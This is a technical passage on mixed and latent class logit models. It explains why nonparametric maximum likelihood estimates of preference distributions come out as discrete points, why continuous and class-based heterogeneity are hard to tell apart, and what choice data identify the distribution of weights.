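In these examples we chose the classes to imitate a continuous distribution that we already knew. An analyst can instead search over all mixing distributions, discrete and continuous, for the one that makes the observed choices most probable, called the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate. Lindsay showed in 1983 that, under mild conditions, this search can always return a finite set of points, even when the weights vary smoothly. According to *Model Building for Semiparametric Mixtures*, by Pilla, Bartolucci and Lindsay, the estimate needs no more points than there are distinct observations in the data.

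Carathéodory's theorem again explains part of this. With n observed choices, the likelihood depends on G only through n numbers, the probabilities that G gives to those choices. If a continuous G achieves the highest likelihood, some distribution with at most n + 1 points gives the same n probabilities and therefore the same likelihood. Li and colleagues use this argument for binary logit choices and note that it holds even when the true distribution is continuous. Lindsay's bound on the number of points is slightly lower.

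This shows that a discrete estimate exists, but not why the search usually rejects continuous ones. For that we need to know what happens to the likelihood when we move a little mass. Let Lᵢ(β) be the probability that weights β give to what unit i chose, and let Pᵢ be the probability under the fitted distribution. Define

D(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ(β)/Pᵢ

Moving a small share of mass to β, taken proportionally from the whole fitted distribution, changes the average log-likelihood at the rate D(β) − 1. At the maximum, no such move can increase the likelihood, so D(β) is at most 1 everywhere. The average of D over the fitted distribution is exactly 1. *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2020) uses these two facts to show that the fitted distribution can have mass only where D reaches its maximum of 1.

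D is a sum of finitely many smooth curves, and it normally reaches its maximum at a few separate points. For the estimate to be a continuous distribution, D would have to equal exactly 1 over a whole interval. Sampling noise almost always prevents this when the data contain many different menus. The estimate therefore consists of separate points because the sample is finite, whatever the true distribution is.

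D is flat in some exceptional cases. Suppose each unit faces the same choice three times, and exactly a quarter of the units never choose A, a quarter choose it once, a quarter twice and a quarter all three times. Then D equals 1 for every β. The uniform distribution and the two equal classes from the earlier example achieve the maximum, as do infinitely many other distributions.

Li and colleagues show that, for binary logit choices, the fitted probabilities of the observed choices are unique, but the mixing distribution that produces them need not be. In an extreme case, two classes of equal size with opposite weights, β and −β, give a probability of one half for every pair of options, because the logistic curve is symmetric. A single class with weights of zero and a normal distribution centred on zero both give the same probability. If each unit chooses only once and the model has no constant,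 the data cannot distinguish these three populations, however much the attributes vary.

The maximum may also not exist unless the analyst limits the size of the weights. For example, if everybody takes the faster option, a larger weight on time always fits better. Li and colleagues therefore search only within a fixed radius. If the true weights lie within that radius and the attributes are bounded, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate holds whether the true distribution is discrete or continuous, so accurate predictions from a set of fitted points are not evidence that the population consists of separate types.

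### How the number of points grows

The estimate usually has far fewer points than the limit of one per observation. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Methods for Binary Response Models with Random Coefficients*, simulated buyers who each saw one price and bought if they were willing to pay at least that much. There was no logit noise. Prices and willingness to pay both came from a standard normal distribution, so the true distribution was continuous. In samples of roughly 150 to 8,100 buyers, the estimate always had a limited number of points, which rose with the sample size.

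The simulation is good evidence that larger samples produce more points from the same continuous population, but it does not establish how fast the number of points grows. Gu and Koenker describe the growth as roughly proportional to √n in their text but as roughly logarithmic in the caption to their plot. Over this range of sample sizes, √n increases more than sevenfold and log n less than twofold.

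Gu and Koenker also studied commuters in Washington, DC. Among 79 commuters without a car, 16 still travelled to work by car. The model let the value of travel time and a threshold for the cost difference between transit and driving vary across commuters. The estimated distribution had 11 points with mass above 0.001. Two of these points represented people who seemed strongly committed to public transport, each with about 5% of the mass, which is equivalent to only about four people in this small sample.

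Each of the 11 points stands for a region. Without logit noise, a choice shows only which side of a line a commuter's preferences fall on, and the 79 lines divided the space of possible preferences into 2,992 small polygons. The likelihood depends only on how much probability mass each polygon contains, so an analyst could replace every point with a continuous distribution within its polygon and get exactly the same fit.

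In another simulation, Gu and Koenker used samples of 500 choices to test whether smoothing the fitted points brought the predicted probabilities closer to the true ones. Smoothing increased the mean absolute error from 0.035 to 0.106 when the population consisted of two types, but reduced it from 0.059 to 0.048 when preferences came from a mixture of two normal distributions. The estimate before smoothing consisted of points in both cases, but the points corresponded to actual types only in the two-type population.

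Mathematicians know more about how fast the number of fitted points grows with sample size when each observation measures a unit's position with normal noise. Koenker and Gu had suggested from numerical evidence that the number is typically of order √n. Polyanskiy and Wu proved that in this case it is at most of order log n with high probability, provided that the true distribution does not have heavy tails. They explain that so few points are enough because the error from replacing a continuous distribution with k well-chosen points shrinks exponentially in k. With k proportional to log n, the two distributions become so similar that a sample of size n is almost never enough to distinguish them.

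Han, Shen and Wu (2026), in *Self-regularization and structural adaptation of NPMLE for Gaussian mixture models*, bound the number of fitted points when positions lie within fixed limits in d dimensions. The number is at most of order (log n/log log n)ᵈ, and some continuous distributions require that many. If the true distribution has a finite number of points, however, the fitted number stays bounded as the sample grows, though it may be larger than the true number. According to an AI-generated manuscript that Han and colleagues cite, without limits on position the fitted number keeps growing even if all units have the same position.

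In principle, we could collect more data and see whether the number of points levels off, but the growth is very slow. With one dimension, log n/log log n is about 3.6 for a thousand observations and 5.3 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in data raises it by less than half. The result is for noisy measurements, which show roughly where each unit lies. As Li and colleagues point out, binary choices don't reveal the weights this directly, so the same rates may not hold for logit.

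Zhang and Volgushev (2026), in *Adaptivity of the NPMLE to finitely discrete mixing distributions in Gaussian/Poisson mixtures*, find a similar contrast when they compare the likelihood of the best-fitting distribution with that of the true one. If the true distribution has a finite number of points, the best fit's advantage stays bounded as the sample grows. Otherwise, the advantage gained by fitting noise grows without limit in absolute terms.

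Their discussion also explains why a continuous G is so hard to recover even when predictions are accurate. Suppose the true weights are uniform on an interval of length 1. If we move this mass onto K points, it must travel an average distance of at least 1/(4K), which is 0.025 for ten points. Halving the distance requires twice as many points. If the number of points grows in proportion to log n, doubling it requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand to a million.

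### Class counts and types

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is often used to choose the number of classes, subtracts half of log n from the log-likelihood for each parameter. In the earlier example, the population has no classes, p is uniform, and each unit makes six choices. Adding a third class improves the expected log-likelihood by about 0.028 nats per unit, but it also adds two parameters, which lowers the score by log n. Using BIC will therefore tend to give two classes for samples of fewer than about 180 units and three for larger samples from the same population.

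Polyanskiy and Wu cite earlier work showing that, given enough data, BIC selects the correct number of components in a mixture if that number is finite. When the distribution is continuous, no number is correct, and BIC selects the number of classes needed to approximate the distribution as precisely as the data allow. More data allow more precision, so selecting more classes as the sample grows is not a failure of BIC. In simulations with logit choices, discussed later, analysts would also choose too many classes in some cases.

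High membership probabilities are not evidence that the classes are real. In the earlier example of a uniform population with three choices per unit, two equal classes fit perfectly. Under the two-class model, a unit that chose A three times has a 0.98 probability of belonging to the class with p = 0.789, and a 0.78 probability of choosing A on a fourth occasion. In the actual population, such a unit could have almost any value of p, though high values are more likely. Its probability of choosing A again is 0.80, the average p among such units. The two predictions are nearly equal, even though the actual population contains no classes.

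The opposite mistake is to treat a class count that has stopped rising as evidence of real types. If every unit makes the same binary choice four times, three classes can fit the data as well as any distribution of the choice probability p. Because each unit made only four choices, a fourth class can never improve the fit, even with a million units and preferences that vary continuously.

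## How a continuous spread reproduces separate classes

A continuous distribution can also reproduce the choices of separate classes. Suppose a population has two classes of equal size, one with β = b and the other with β = −b, where β is again the utility of A minus the utility of B. If each unit answers the same question three times, a normal distribution of β with mean zero and the right standard deviation gives exactly the same choice frequencies, so the data could not reveal the classes however many units were observed.

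### The matching normal

With three repeats, the frequencies depend only on the first three moments of p, the probability that a unit chooses A. In both populations β and −β are equally common, so p is distributed symmetrically around 1/2. Its mean is 1/2 and the average of (p − 1/2)³ is zero, so the two populations produce the same frequencies if p has the same variance in both. In the normal population this variance rises steadily from 0 towards 1/4 as the standard deviation s increases, so exactly one value of s matches each b.

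Finding that value takes some work, because the moments of p have no simple formula when β is normal. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, develop approximations that are accurate up to the eighth moment. A rougher method is enough here. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve Φ that has the same slope at zero:

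1/(1 + exp(−β)) ≈ Φ(cβ), with c = √(π/8) ≈ 0.627

Under this approximation, a unit chooses A when cβ plus a standard normal noise term is positive. Two choices by the same unit share β, so the two sums have correlation ρ = c²s²/(1 + c²s²), and both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

When b = 1.317, the value at which the two classes earlier matched a uniform spread of p, a unit drawn at random chooses A on both of two occasions with probability 1/3. Setting the formula equal to 1/3 gives ρ = 1/2, so cs = 1 and s is about 1.6. When b = 3, the probability is 0.455, which gives ρ = 0.96 and s of about 7.8. Numerical integration with the exact logistic curve gives s = 1.69 and s = 8.64, respectively. The approximation is less accurate for the wider distribution because the approximating curve fits the logistic curve best near zero.

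The two classes at ±3 have a standard deviation of 3, but the matching normal distribution needs one of 8.64. A normal distribution always has many units near zero, and these choose erratically. To reproduce the overall consistency of the two classes, the remaining units must be almost perfectly consistent. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2026) describes this as a general problem with panel data. If the assumed form of G is wrong, the model can match the consistency of people's choices only by changing the spread of the weights, so the estimated spread may overstate how much tastes differ.

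### Where a single normal fails

A fourth choice breaks the match. For the classes at ±3 and the normal with standard deviation 8.64, the predicted shares are as follows.

| Times A is chosen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | 0.412 | 0.082 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.412 |
| Normal | 0.417 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.060 | 0.417 |

If the two-class model is true, its expected log-likelihood leads the normal's by 5 nats after about 200 units. With classes at ±1.317, this takes more than 1,000 units because the classes' choices overlap more. With classes at ±3 and 20 choices per unit, the normal predicts that about 9% of units choose A between 6 and 14 times, whereas the two-class model predicts about 1 unit in 4,000. The normal also predicts that more than two thirds of units give the same answer all 20 times, compared with 38% under the two-class model.

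When classes differ in size, a normal distribution can stop matching them at a smaller number of choices per unit. Suppose 90% of units choose A with probability 0.1 and the other 10% with probability 0.9. A normal has only a mean and a standard deviation to adjust, so it can match the choice frequencies for two choices per unit but generally not for three. Here a mean of −2.64 and a standard deviation of 2.30 reproduce every frequency for two choices. With a third choice, this normal predicts that 9.1% of units choose A exactly twice, but the true figure is 4.9%. A skewed distribution could fit better, but the analyst would have to think of trying one.

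A normal distribution can also give some units a weight with the wrong sign. For the earlier commuters, half with a weight of −0.25 on each dollar and half with −0.75, a normal with the same mean and standard deviation makes the weight positive for about 2%. Even this small overlap with zero makes average willingness to pay meaningless, as Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. Willingness to pay for an attribute is its weight divided by the price weight, which can be arbitrarily close to zero on either side, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large and has no finite mean. A lognormal avoids this problem, but it also has only one peak.

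### Mixtures of normals and classes with internal variation

An analyst does not have to choose between points and a single bell curve. A mixture of normals gives each class its own normal distribution of weights:

g(β) = Σₖ πₖ N(β; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here μₖ is the average set of weights in class k and Σₖ is their covariance matrix. With one class, this is the ordinary random-coefficient model. If every Σₖ shrinks to zero, it becomes a latent class model. The two models are therefore the ends of a continuous range. *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (Keane and Wasi, 2012) calls the intermediate form "mixed-mixed" logit.

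Greene and Hensher (2013), in *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity*, built a similar model by starting with latent classes and letting the weights vary randomly within each class. They applied it to hypothetical choices about freight transport in Australia. Vij and Krueger report that the distributions within the classes were triangular, and note that such models usually have few classes because they require so much computation. The number of parameters also grows quickly. With five weights, three ordinary classes need 17 parameters, while two normals with unrestricted covariances need 41.

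In these models, a class may not be a separate cluster. Two equal normals centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of about 1.3, give the same frequencies for three repeated choices as the two points at ±1.317 and the single normal with standard deviation 1.69. This mixture has two classes but only one peak, at zero. An equal mixture of two normals with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if each centre is more than one standard deviation from the midpoint. To claim that a population has clusters, an analyst would need to show that the fitted density has a gap or at least a dip, and that the data rule out similar densities that have neither.

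### Estimating the weights of a single unit

It is tempting to look for clusters by estimating each unit's weights and plotting them. Bayes' theorem gives a distribution for the weights of unit n, given its choices i₁, …, i_T and the fitted density g:

h(β | i₁, …, i_T) = L(i₁; β) × … × L(i_T; β) × g(β) / P(i₁, …, i_T)

For a latent class model, the same rule gives the membership probabilities discussed earlier. Analysts usually report the mean of h as the unit's estimate. This mean combines information from the unit's own choices and the fitted population. With few choices, it stays close to the population average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

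Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, measured how quickly shrinkage fades. They simulated customers choosing among three options, with two weights that each followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. If the analyst guesses the population mean for everybody, the average error is 0.8. Using each customer's choices reduces it to about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten and 0.25 after fifty. The standard deviation of the estimates is only about 40% of the true one after one choice and a little over 80% after ten, so a histogram of the estimates would make the population look more uniform than it is.

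The estimates can still be useful. Revelt and Train fitted the model to customers' choices among electricity suppliers, holding back the last choice of each of 361 customers. Using customers' earlier choices raised the average predicted probability of the supplier they actually chose from 0.35 to 0.50, although the prediction became worse for 101 customers.

The shape of the histogram, however, depends heavily on the assumed G. In the earlier example, with three repeats of one question and classes at ±1.317, there are only four possible estimates, one for each number of times a unit chose A. If the analyst assumes two classes, the estimates are −1.27, −0.76, 0.76 and 1.27, which look like two clumps with a gap between them. Under the matching normal, they are −1.72, −0.53, 0.53 and 1.72, which are almost evenly spaced. The data and the likelihood are the same in both cases, so the gap comes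 entirely from the assumption.

McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, found the same thing in medical data. They modelled whether each of 1,378 women had high blood pressure at up to four visits, with a random constant for each woman. They fitted the model with normal, exponential, flexible skewed and three-point distributions for the constants. The estimated trend over the visits was between 0.84 and 0.87 in every version, but the shape of the histogram of the women's estimated constants followed the assumed distribution. McCulloch and Neuhaus conclude that such histograms are unreliable for checking the form of G.

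A continuous distribution reproduces separate classes better when the panel is longer. Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, cite results for models with continuous outcomes in which the true shape of the distribution becomes visible once each unit has enough observations. They also simulated binary choices by 200 units whose constants came from two well-separated normals. Assuming a single normal pulled the estimates of these constants towards zero, where there were few units, while the correct model pulled them towards the centre of one component or the other. With 20 choices per unit, the mean squared error was 0.51 for the single normal and 0.44 for the correct model. With 80 choices, the errors were 0.15 and 0.13.

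Vu and colleagues advise analysts to reconsider a normal G if the estimates look clearly non-normal. This advice is sound because a normal G tends to smooth out clusters, so any that still appear must come from the choices. But when panels are short, a smooth histogram of estimates from a normal G is only weak evidence against classes.

Clustering the estimates does not show that separate classes exist, because a clustering algorithm would also divide a population with no gaps. Revelt clustered the estimates for the electricity customers and identified five clusters, including one that disliked prices varying by season or time of day. The underlying model had normal and lognormal weights, so its fitted distribution had one peak. The five clusters may still be a convenient way to divide up the customers.

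Revelt and Train also suggest checking the model by averaging h over all units and comparing the result with the fitted G. A large difference indicates a misspecified model or an estimation error. The comparison must cover the whole shape of the distribution, because if G is normal and its mean and variance maximise the likelihood, the average of h has that same mean and variance whatever the true distribution is. Revelt and Train mainly compared means and standard deviations, and for normal weights, close agreement between these is not evidence against clusters.

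### Differences in consistency

So far the units have differed in what they prefer, but they may differ only in how consistently they choose. This happens when their weights differ by a common factor. Suppose every commuter values a minute at 40 cents, but half have weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.25 per dollar, and the other half have weights three times as large. If the car saves 20 minutes and costs $4 more than the bus, the first group drives with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.95. An analyst who saw only this trip might conclude that the second group likes cars more. But if the car costs $12 more, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.05, so the second group is now less likely to drive than the first.

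The scaled logit model represents this pattern by multiplying one fixed set of weights, α, by a positive number for each unit:

βₙ = σₙα

A larger σₙ means less noise relative to the recorded attributes. If units differ only in σₙ, their weights lie on a single ray from zero, and σₙ usually varies continuously, often with a lognormal distribution. A latent class model fitted to such a population may divide the ray into "decisive" and "indifferent" classes even though all units make the same trade-offs.

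The generalised logit model also lets the trade-offs vary. It splits a unit's weights into the population average a and a personal deviation eₙ:

βₙ = σₙa + [γ + σₙ(1 − γ)]eₙ

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, σₙ multiplies the whole set of weights, and if γ = 1, it multiplies only the average. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues developed the model in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) in response to researchers who argued that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale. Many later users claimed that the model could separate the two.

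Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that the two cannot be separated, because a unit's scale and tastes affect choices only through their product. A model with a separate random scale may fit better merely because the product of two random terms has a more flexible distribution.

Hess and Rose tested this on 17,020 choices between two routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. With correlated normal weights on time and cost, the log-likelihood was −9,654. Multiplying those weights by a lognormal scale raised it to −9,347. This gain could reflect variation in scale or a change in the shape of G, because the product of a normal and a lognormal variable is not normal. Hess and Rose then used lognormal weights, which stay lognormal when multiplied by a lognormal scale. A model with correlated lognormal weights and no separate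 scale reached −9,326.7, and one with independent lognormal weights and a random scale reached −9,326.5. Both models had five parameters and fit almost equally well, so the apparent evidence for random scale had disappeared.

Hess and Train extend the argument to correlation between weights. Variation in scale makes all the weights larger or smaller together, but ordinary tastes can also move together. In a study of appliance purchases, for example, customers who responded strongly to rebates also tended to respond strongly to cheap loans. A mixed logit with K random weights can have K(K − 1)/2 separate correlations. The usual generalised logit represents them all with a single parameter, which absorbs correlation from any source. Latent class models already allow scale to differ between classes, since each class has its own weights. Adding a random scale within classes makes the model more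 flexible but does not separate scale from taste.

I find this argument convincing for models that infer both kinds of variation from choices alone. Hess and Rose do not deny that some people choose more erratically than others, and they suggest using outside information, such as a measure of how engaged a respondent was with the survey. But this measure may be related to tastes as well as to noise.

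Scale does not affect the ratios of the weights, so these ratios partially test whether classes differ in tastes or only in noise. Two classes that would pay 40 cents and 7 cents to save a minute must differ in more than noise. If both would pay 40 cents, their choices cannot confirm that their tastes differ. The test is least useful for a class whose weights are all close to zero, because a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers is very imprecise. The units in such a class may have unusual preferences, or they may have ordinary preferences but choose almost at random.

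## What kinds of choice data identify the distribution of weights

Classes and continuous distributions can fit the data considered so far about equally well because those data only weakly constrain G, the distribution of weights. Richer data constrain G more, and under some conditions they determine it completely. G is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would be consistent with only one distribution. Even then, a sample of realistic size may be too small to show the shape of G, and this is often a harder problem than identification.

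### One choice per unit

If every unit chooses once from the same menu of J options, the data contain only J − 1 free shares. Suppose 60% of buyers choose A over B. This would be expected if every buyer chose A with probability 0.6, but also if half chose it with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. The data therefore identify the average probability of choosing A, but not how that probability varies across buyers.

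Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices from menus with varied attributes can determine the whole distribution of weights, G, even if the attributes vary only within a small range. The analyst need not assume a shape for G or decide in advance whether it is discrete.

A case with two options shows how this is possible. Let the utility difference between them be a + βx, where x is the difference in one attribute and a is a constant shared by everyone. Write Λ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) for the logistic curve. The share choosing the first option is

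P(x) = ∫ Λ(a + βx) dG(β)

At x = 0 the weight drops out, so the share is Λ(a) and reveals a. Differentiating m times with respect to x and then setting x to zero gives

P⁽ᵐ⁾(0) = Λ⁽ᵐ⁾(a) × E[βᵐ]

The left side comes from the data and the first factor on the right comes from the logistic curve, so dividing the left side by that factor gives the m-th moment of G. If a = 1, for example, the first two derivatives of the logistic curve are 0.197 and −0.091. A share with zero slope and a second derivative of −0.091 at x = 0 therefore implies an average weight of 0 and an average squared weight of 1. Higher derivatives give the higher moments.

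Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, set out what this kind of argument needs:

- The analyst knows the distribution of the noise, for example that it is extreme-value.
- The weights are independent of the noise and, in the simplest case, of the attributes on offer.
- The attributes vary continuously near zero.
- The moments of G exist and determine it. They do if the weights lie within fixed limits. They do not if G is lognormal, because other distributions have exactly the same moments, although an analyst who assumes a lognormal may still be able to identify its parameters.
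- None of the derivatives Λ⁽ᵐ⁾(a) is zero. This fails only for a set of constants with measure zero, meaning that a constant drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be in it.

One of the exceptional constants is a = 0, a natural value when two options differ only in their recorded attributes. The second derivative of the logistic curve is zero there, so the curvature of P does not identify the spread of the weights. This is why two equal classes with opposite weights looked like coin flipping in an earlier example. A nonzero constant breaks the symmetry: with a = 1, x = 1 and classes at 2 and −2, the share is 0.61, compared with 0.73 if everyone had a weight of zero.

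Li and colleagues prove a related result for binary choices without a constant. Suppose G consists of a finite number of classes, none has weights of zero, and no two have opposite weights. If the attributes vary throughout some region around zero, no other distribution with bounded weights, discrete or continuous, gives the same choice probabilities. So if a population does consist of such classes, unlimited data of this kind would rule out every continuous distribution with bounded weights.

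The estimated moments depend on the assumption that the noise is logit, since a different noise distribution would change every Λ⁽ᵐ⁾(a). Allen and Rehbeck avoid this assumption by comparing how the demand for each option responds to the attributes of the others. In models of maximising choice, these responses are linked, because average demand is the derivative of a single function and the order of differentiation does not matter. With two goods and one attribute each, the links give four equations in four unknowns once the analyst fixes the scale of one weight. The method still requires the weights to be independent of the noise. In *A Note on Nonparametric Identification of Distributions of Random Coefficients in Multinomial Choice Models*, Fox (2021) identifies the joint distribution of weights and noise, but only with very wide variation in the attributes.

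### Why the shape of G is hard to estimate

Small variation in the attributes is enough in theory to identify the distribution, but it can require enormous samples. For example, two equal classes at −1 and 1 have the same mean (0) and standard deviation (1) as a standard normal distribution. With a still at 1, the share at x = 0.5 is 0.7200 for the classes and 0.7206 for the normal. It would take about 2.5 million choices for this difference to reach two standard errors. At x = 5, the shares are 0.51 and 0.57, and about 220 choices are enough.

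Distinguishing the models requires both small and large differences between the options. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 10 would give the same share as the classes at x = 5 (0.51), but it would predict 0.57 at x = 0.5, where the classes give 0.72.

Statisticians usually expect the error of an estimate to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that four times as many choices halve it. Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, shows that when the analyst leaves the shape of G open in mixed logit, no estimator can achieve this parametric rate for the cumulative distribution of G, which gives the share of units with weights below some value, or for its quantiles, such as the median weight. The result holds even when the attributes vary widely and the constants in the model are known.

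The share of units with weights below c cannot be estimated at the parametric rate because the logit formula is smooth. This share, like many features of G, is the population average of some function r(β). Escanciano shows that such an average can be estimated at the parametric rate only if r(β) is a weighted combination of the choice probabilities that weights β imply on the various menus. Any such combination changes smoothly with β, but for the share below c, r(β) jumps from 1 to 0 at c. Combinations that approximate the jump more closely need larger positive and negative terms, which magnify the sampling error.

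Predictions do not have the same problem. The share of commuters who would drive when the car saves 20 minutes is an average choice probability, so it already has the required form if the data include that menu. This is another reason forecasts can be accurate when the shape of G is uncertain.

Assuming a shape for G also restores the parametric rate of convergence. If G is normal, its quantiles follow from its mean and standard deviation, and if G has exactly three identified classes, the researcher only has to estimate three points and their shares. Published class shares often have small standard errors for this reason, but these standard errors, like membership probabilities, are calculated on the assumption that the classes exist.

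A gap between clusters is a range of weights that few units have. The share of units in that range is the difference between two values of the cumulative distribution, so it has the same problem. Suppose that buyers differ in the value v they place on a product, prices vary, and a buyer facing price p buys with probability Λ(v − p). The slope of the demand curve then traces the density of v, but the noise blurs it. If the density rises and falls in regular waves, with empty gaps between the peaks, the blur reduces the height of the waves. Away from the ends of the range, they keep 42% of their height if the peaks are 8 units apart, 7% if they are 4 apart and only 0.1% if they are 2 apart. (A buyer whose value exceeds the price by one unit buys 73% of the time.)

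Undoing the blur magnifies the sampling error by the same factor. Compared with choices made without noise, an analyst would need about 6 times as many choices to detect the gaps when the peaks are 8 apart, 200 times as many when they are 4 apart and a million times as many when they are 2 apart. Whether a given data set can show that G has gaps therefore depends on the size of the gaps. The data may be enough to rule out a continuous bridge between two distant clusters but not to show whether there are smaller gaps within each cluster.

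Choosing the number of classes by predictive accuracy does not solve the problem. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the population had eight classes, the options differed in three attributes, and the analyst had 18,000 choices. The maximum number of points in the fitted distribution was set by cross-validation, which compares models by their predictions for choices left out of the fitting. This maximum was above eight in 47 of 50 runs. The extra points helped the predictions, or at least did them little harm, but they did not correspond to extra classes.

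### Several choices from the same unit

Two choices from the same unit provide information that single choices cannot, however many units are observed. In the earlier example of car people and bus people, each commuter's choices on two days could show whether commuters kept the same weights, which daily totals could not.

Repeating one question T times reveals only T moments of the choice probability, as in the earlier examples, so it is better to vary the attributes as well. In the buyer example, an analyst could offer each buyer prices close to the value they seem to place on the product, where their choices are most informative. After T such choices, the standard error of a buyer's estimated value is about 2/√T, or 0.4 for 25 choices and 0.2 for 100. The estimates still blur the density, but much less than single choices do. The table gives the height of the waves that remains after this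 blurring.

| Distance between peaks | 1 choice per buyer | 25 choices | 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 7% | 82% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 45% | 82% |

These figures are a best case, because real questions are rarely so well targeted and most models have several weights. They also assume that each buyer keeps the same value throughout. The reasoning behind Escanciano's result still applies for any fixed T, because the probability of a whole sequence is a product of smooth logit probabilities, which is also smooth. Long panels can make the problem too small to matter for gaps of a given size, but they do not remove it.

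Observing many more buyers is a poor substitute for observing each buyer many times. Data on 100,000 buyers who each choose once give a very precise estimate of a badly blurred version of the density of weights. With a thousand buyers who each choose 100 times, the estimate is noisier but of a much less blurred density.

### Rankings and pairwise comparisons with a known number of classes

A ranking is also a set of linked choices. In the Plackett–Luce model, a unit chooses its favourite option by the logit formula, then chooses again from the remaining options until it has ranked them all. All of these choices use the same utilities. With two options, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which i beats j with probability cᵢ/(cᵢ + cⱼ), where cᵢ is the exponential of option i's utility. Each option has its own utility, and no recorded attributes connect these utilities.

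Researchers have worked out when such data identify a mixture of k classes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identify". Strict identifiability requires that the data determine the class utilities and shares uniquely, whatever their values, apart from the labels of the classes. Generic identifiability allows exceptions on a set of measure zero.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, use the strict meaning. Suppose some units list their top l₁ options in order, and others rank sets of l₂ options the analyst picked. A mixture of k classes is not identifiable if l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1. If the data contain only top lists, l₂ counts as 1, so lists of each unit's top two options cannot identify two classes, because l₁ + l₂ and 2k − 1 both equal 3. Two classes can be identified from lists of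 the top three options, from rankings of four options, from single choices from menus of two, three and four options, or from top-two lists combined with pairwise comparisons.

The original proof for full rankings, in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), constructs two different populations that produce every ranking with the same probability. It takes 2k sets of utilities and finds a multiplier for each, k of them positive and k negative, such that the weighted probabilities of each ranking add up to zero. The sets with positive multipliers are the k classes of one population, and the sets with negative multipliers are the k classes of the other. Each class's share is the absolute value of its multiplier, rescaled so that the shares in each population add up to one.

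*MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example of two populations that rankings of three options cannot distinguish. Half of the first population ranks four options A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In the second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three options are distributed identically in both populations. The populations differ only in whether the members who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three options contains both pairs. In a simulation in the same paper, attempts to recover three or four classes from pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing.

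Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pairwise comparisons alone generically identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry classes if there are at least five options. The data need not record which comparisons came from the same unit. Earlier methods needed richer data, such as several comparisons known to come from one class, or choices from menus of three as well as pairs.

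Four options are too few because they form only six pairs, each giving one equation, and there are seven unknowns. These are three relative utilities for each of the two classes and one class share. Five options give ten equations for nine unknowns, but having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a system of polynomial equations. They show that, under a technical condition, checking the number of solutions at one well-chosen set of values is enough to establish it for almost all others, and they do this check by computer.

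This is consistent with Zhao and Xia's result, because generic identification allows exceptions, such as two equal classes with opposite utilities. A population close to this exception is generically identified, but recovering its classes would take a very large sample.

All these ranking theorems assume a fixed number of classes. Zhang and colleagues' result rules out a second two-class explanation of the same comparisons, but it does not rule out three classes or a continuous distribution. With five options, a normal distribution of utilities has four means and ten variances and covariances to adjust, which is more than the ten rates in the data. An analyst who fits two classes, finds a unique solution and concludes that there are two types has assumed the conclusion. More options do make the two-class model easier to reject. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the model has only 19 parameters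 with which to match them. (Inconsistent cycles of pairwise choices offer a different kind of test, which the next section covers.)

### Choices in a known order

The discussion so far has assumed that each unit's weights stay fixed. If the analyst records the order of the choices, the model can let the weights change over the sequence. They may jump between a few values or drift gradually, which is the contrast between classes and continuous variation within a single unit.

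A hidden Markov model represents jumps. On each occasion the unit is in one of K hidden states, each with its own weights, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. This is a latent class model in which membership can change. The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which the weights on occasion t are the previous weights plus a small normal step:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

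How quickly a unit's choices stop resembling its earlier ones reveals very little about whether its weights switch between discrete states or drift continuously. Suppose a unit has two equally common states and switches with probability 0.01 after each choice. The correlation between its weights k choices apart is 0.98ᵏ, which falls to one half after about 34 choices. The correlation is also 0.98ᵏ if a weight instead drifts in small, normally distributed steps and moves 2% of the way back to its average after each choice.

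A switch and a steady change differ in the path β takes between one level and the next. Suppose a unit chooses A with probability 0.8 in the first half of a run and 0.2 in the second half. The best-fitting model in which β falls at a steady rate fits worse than the true model by about 0.044 nats per choice, so it takes about 110 choices for the difference to reach 5 nats. If β instead falls steadily, taking the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, the best model with one switch at the midpoint has probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34. It fits worse than the true model by only 0.017 nats per choice, so a difference of 5 nats takes about 290 choices.

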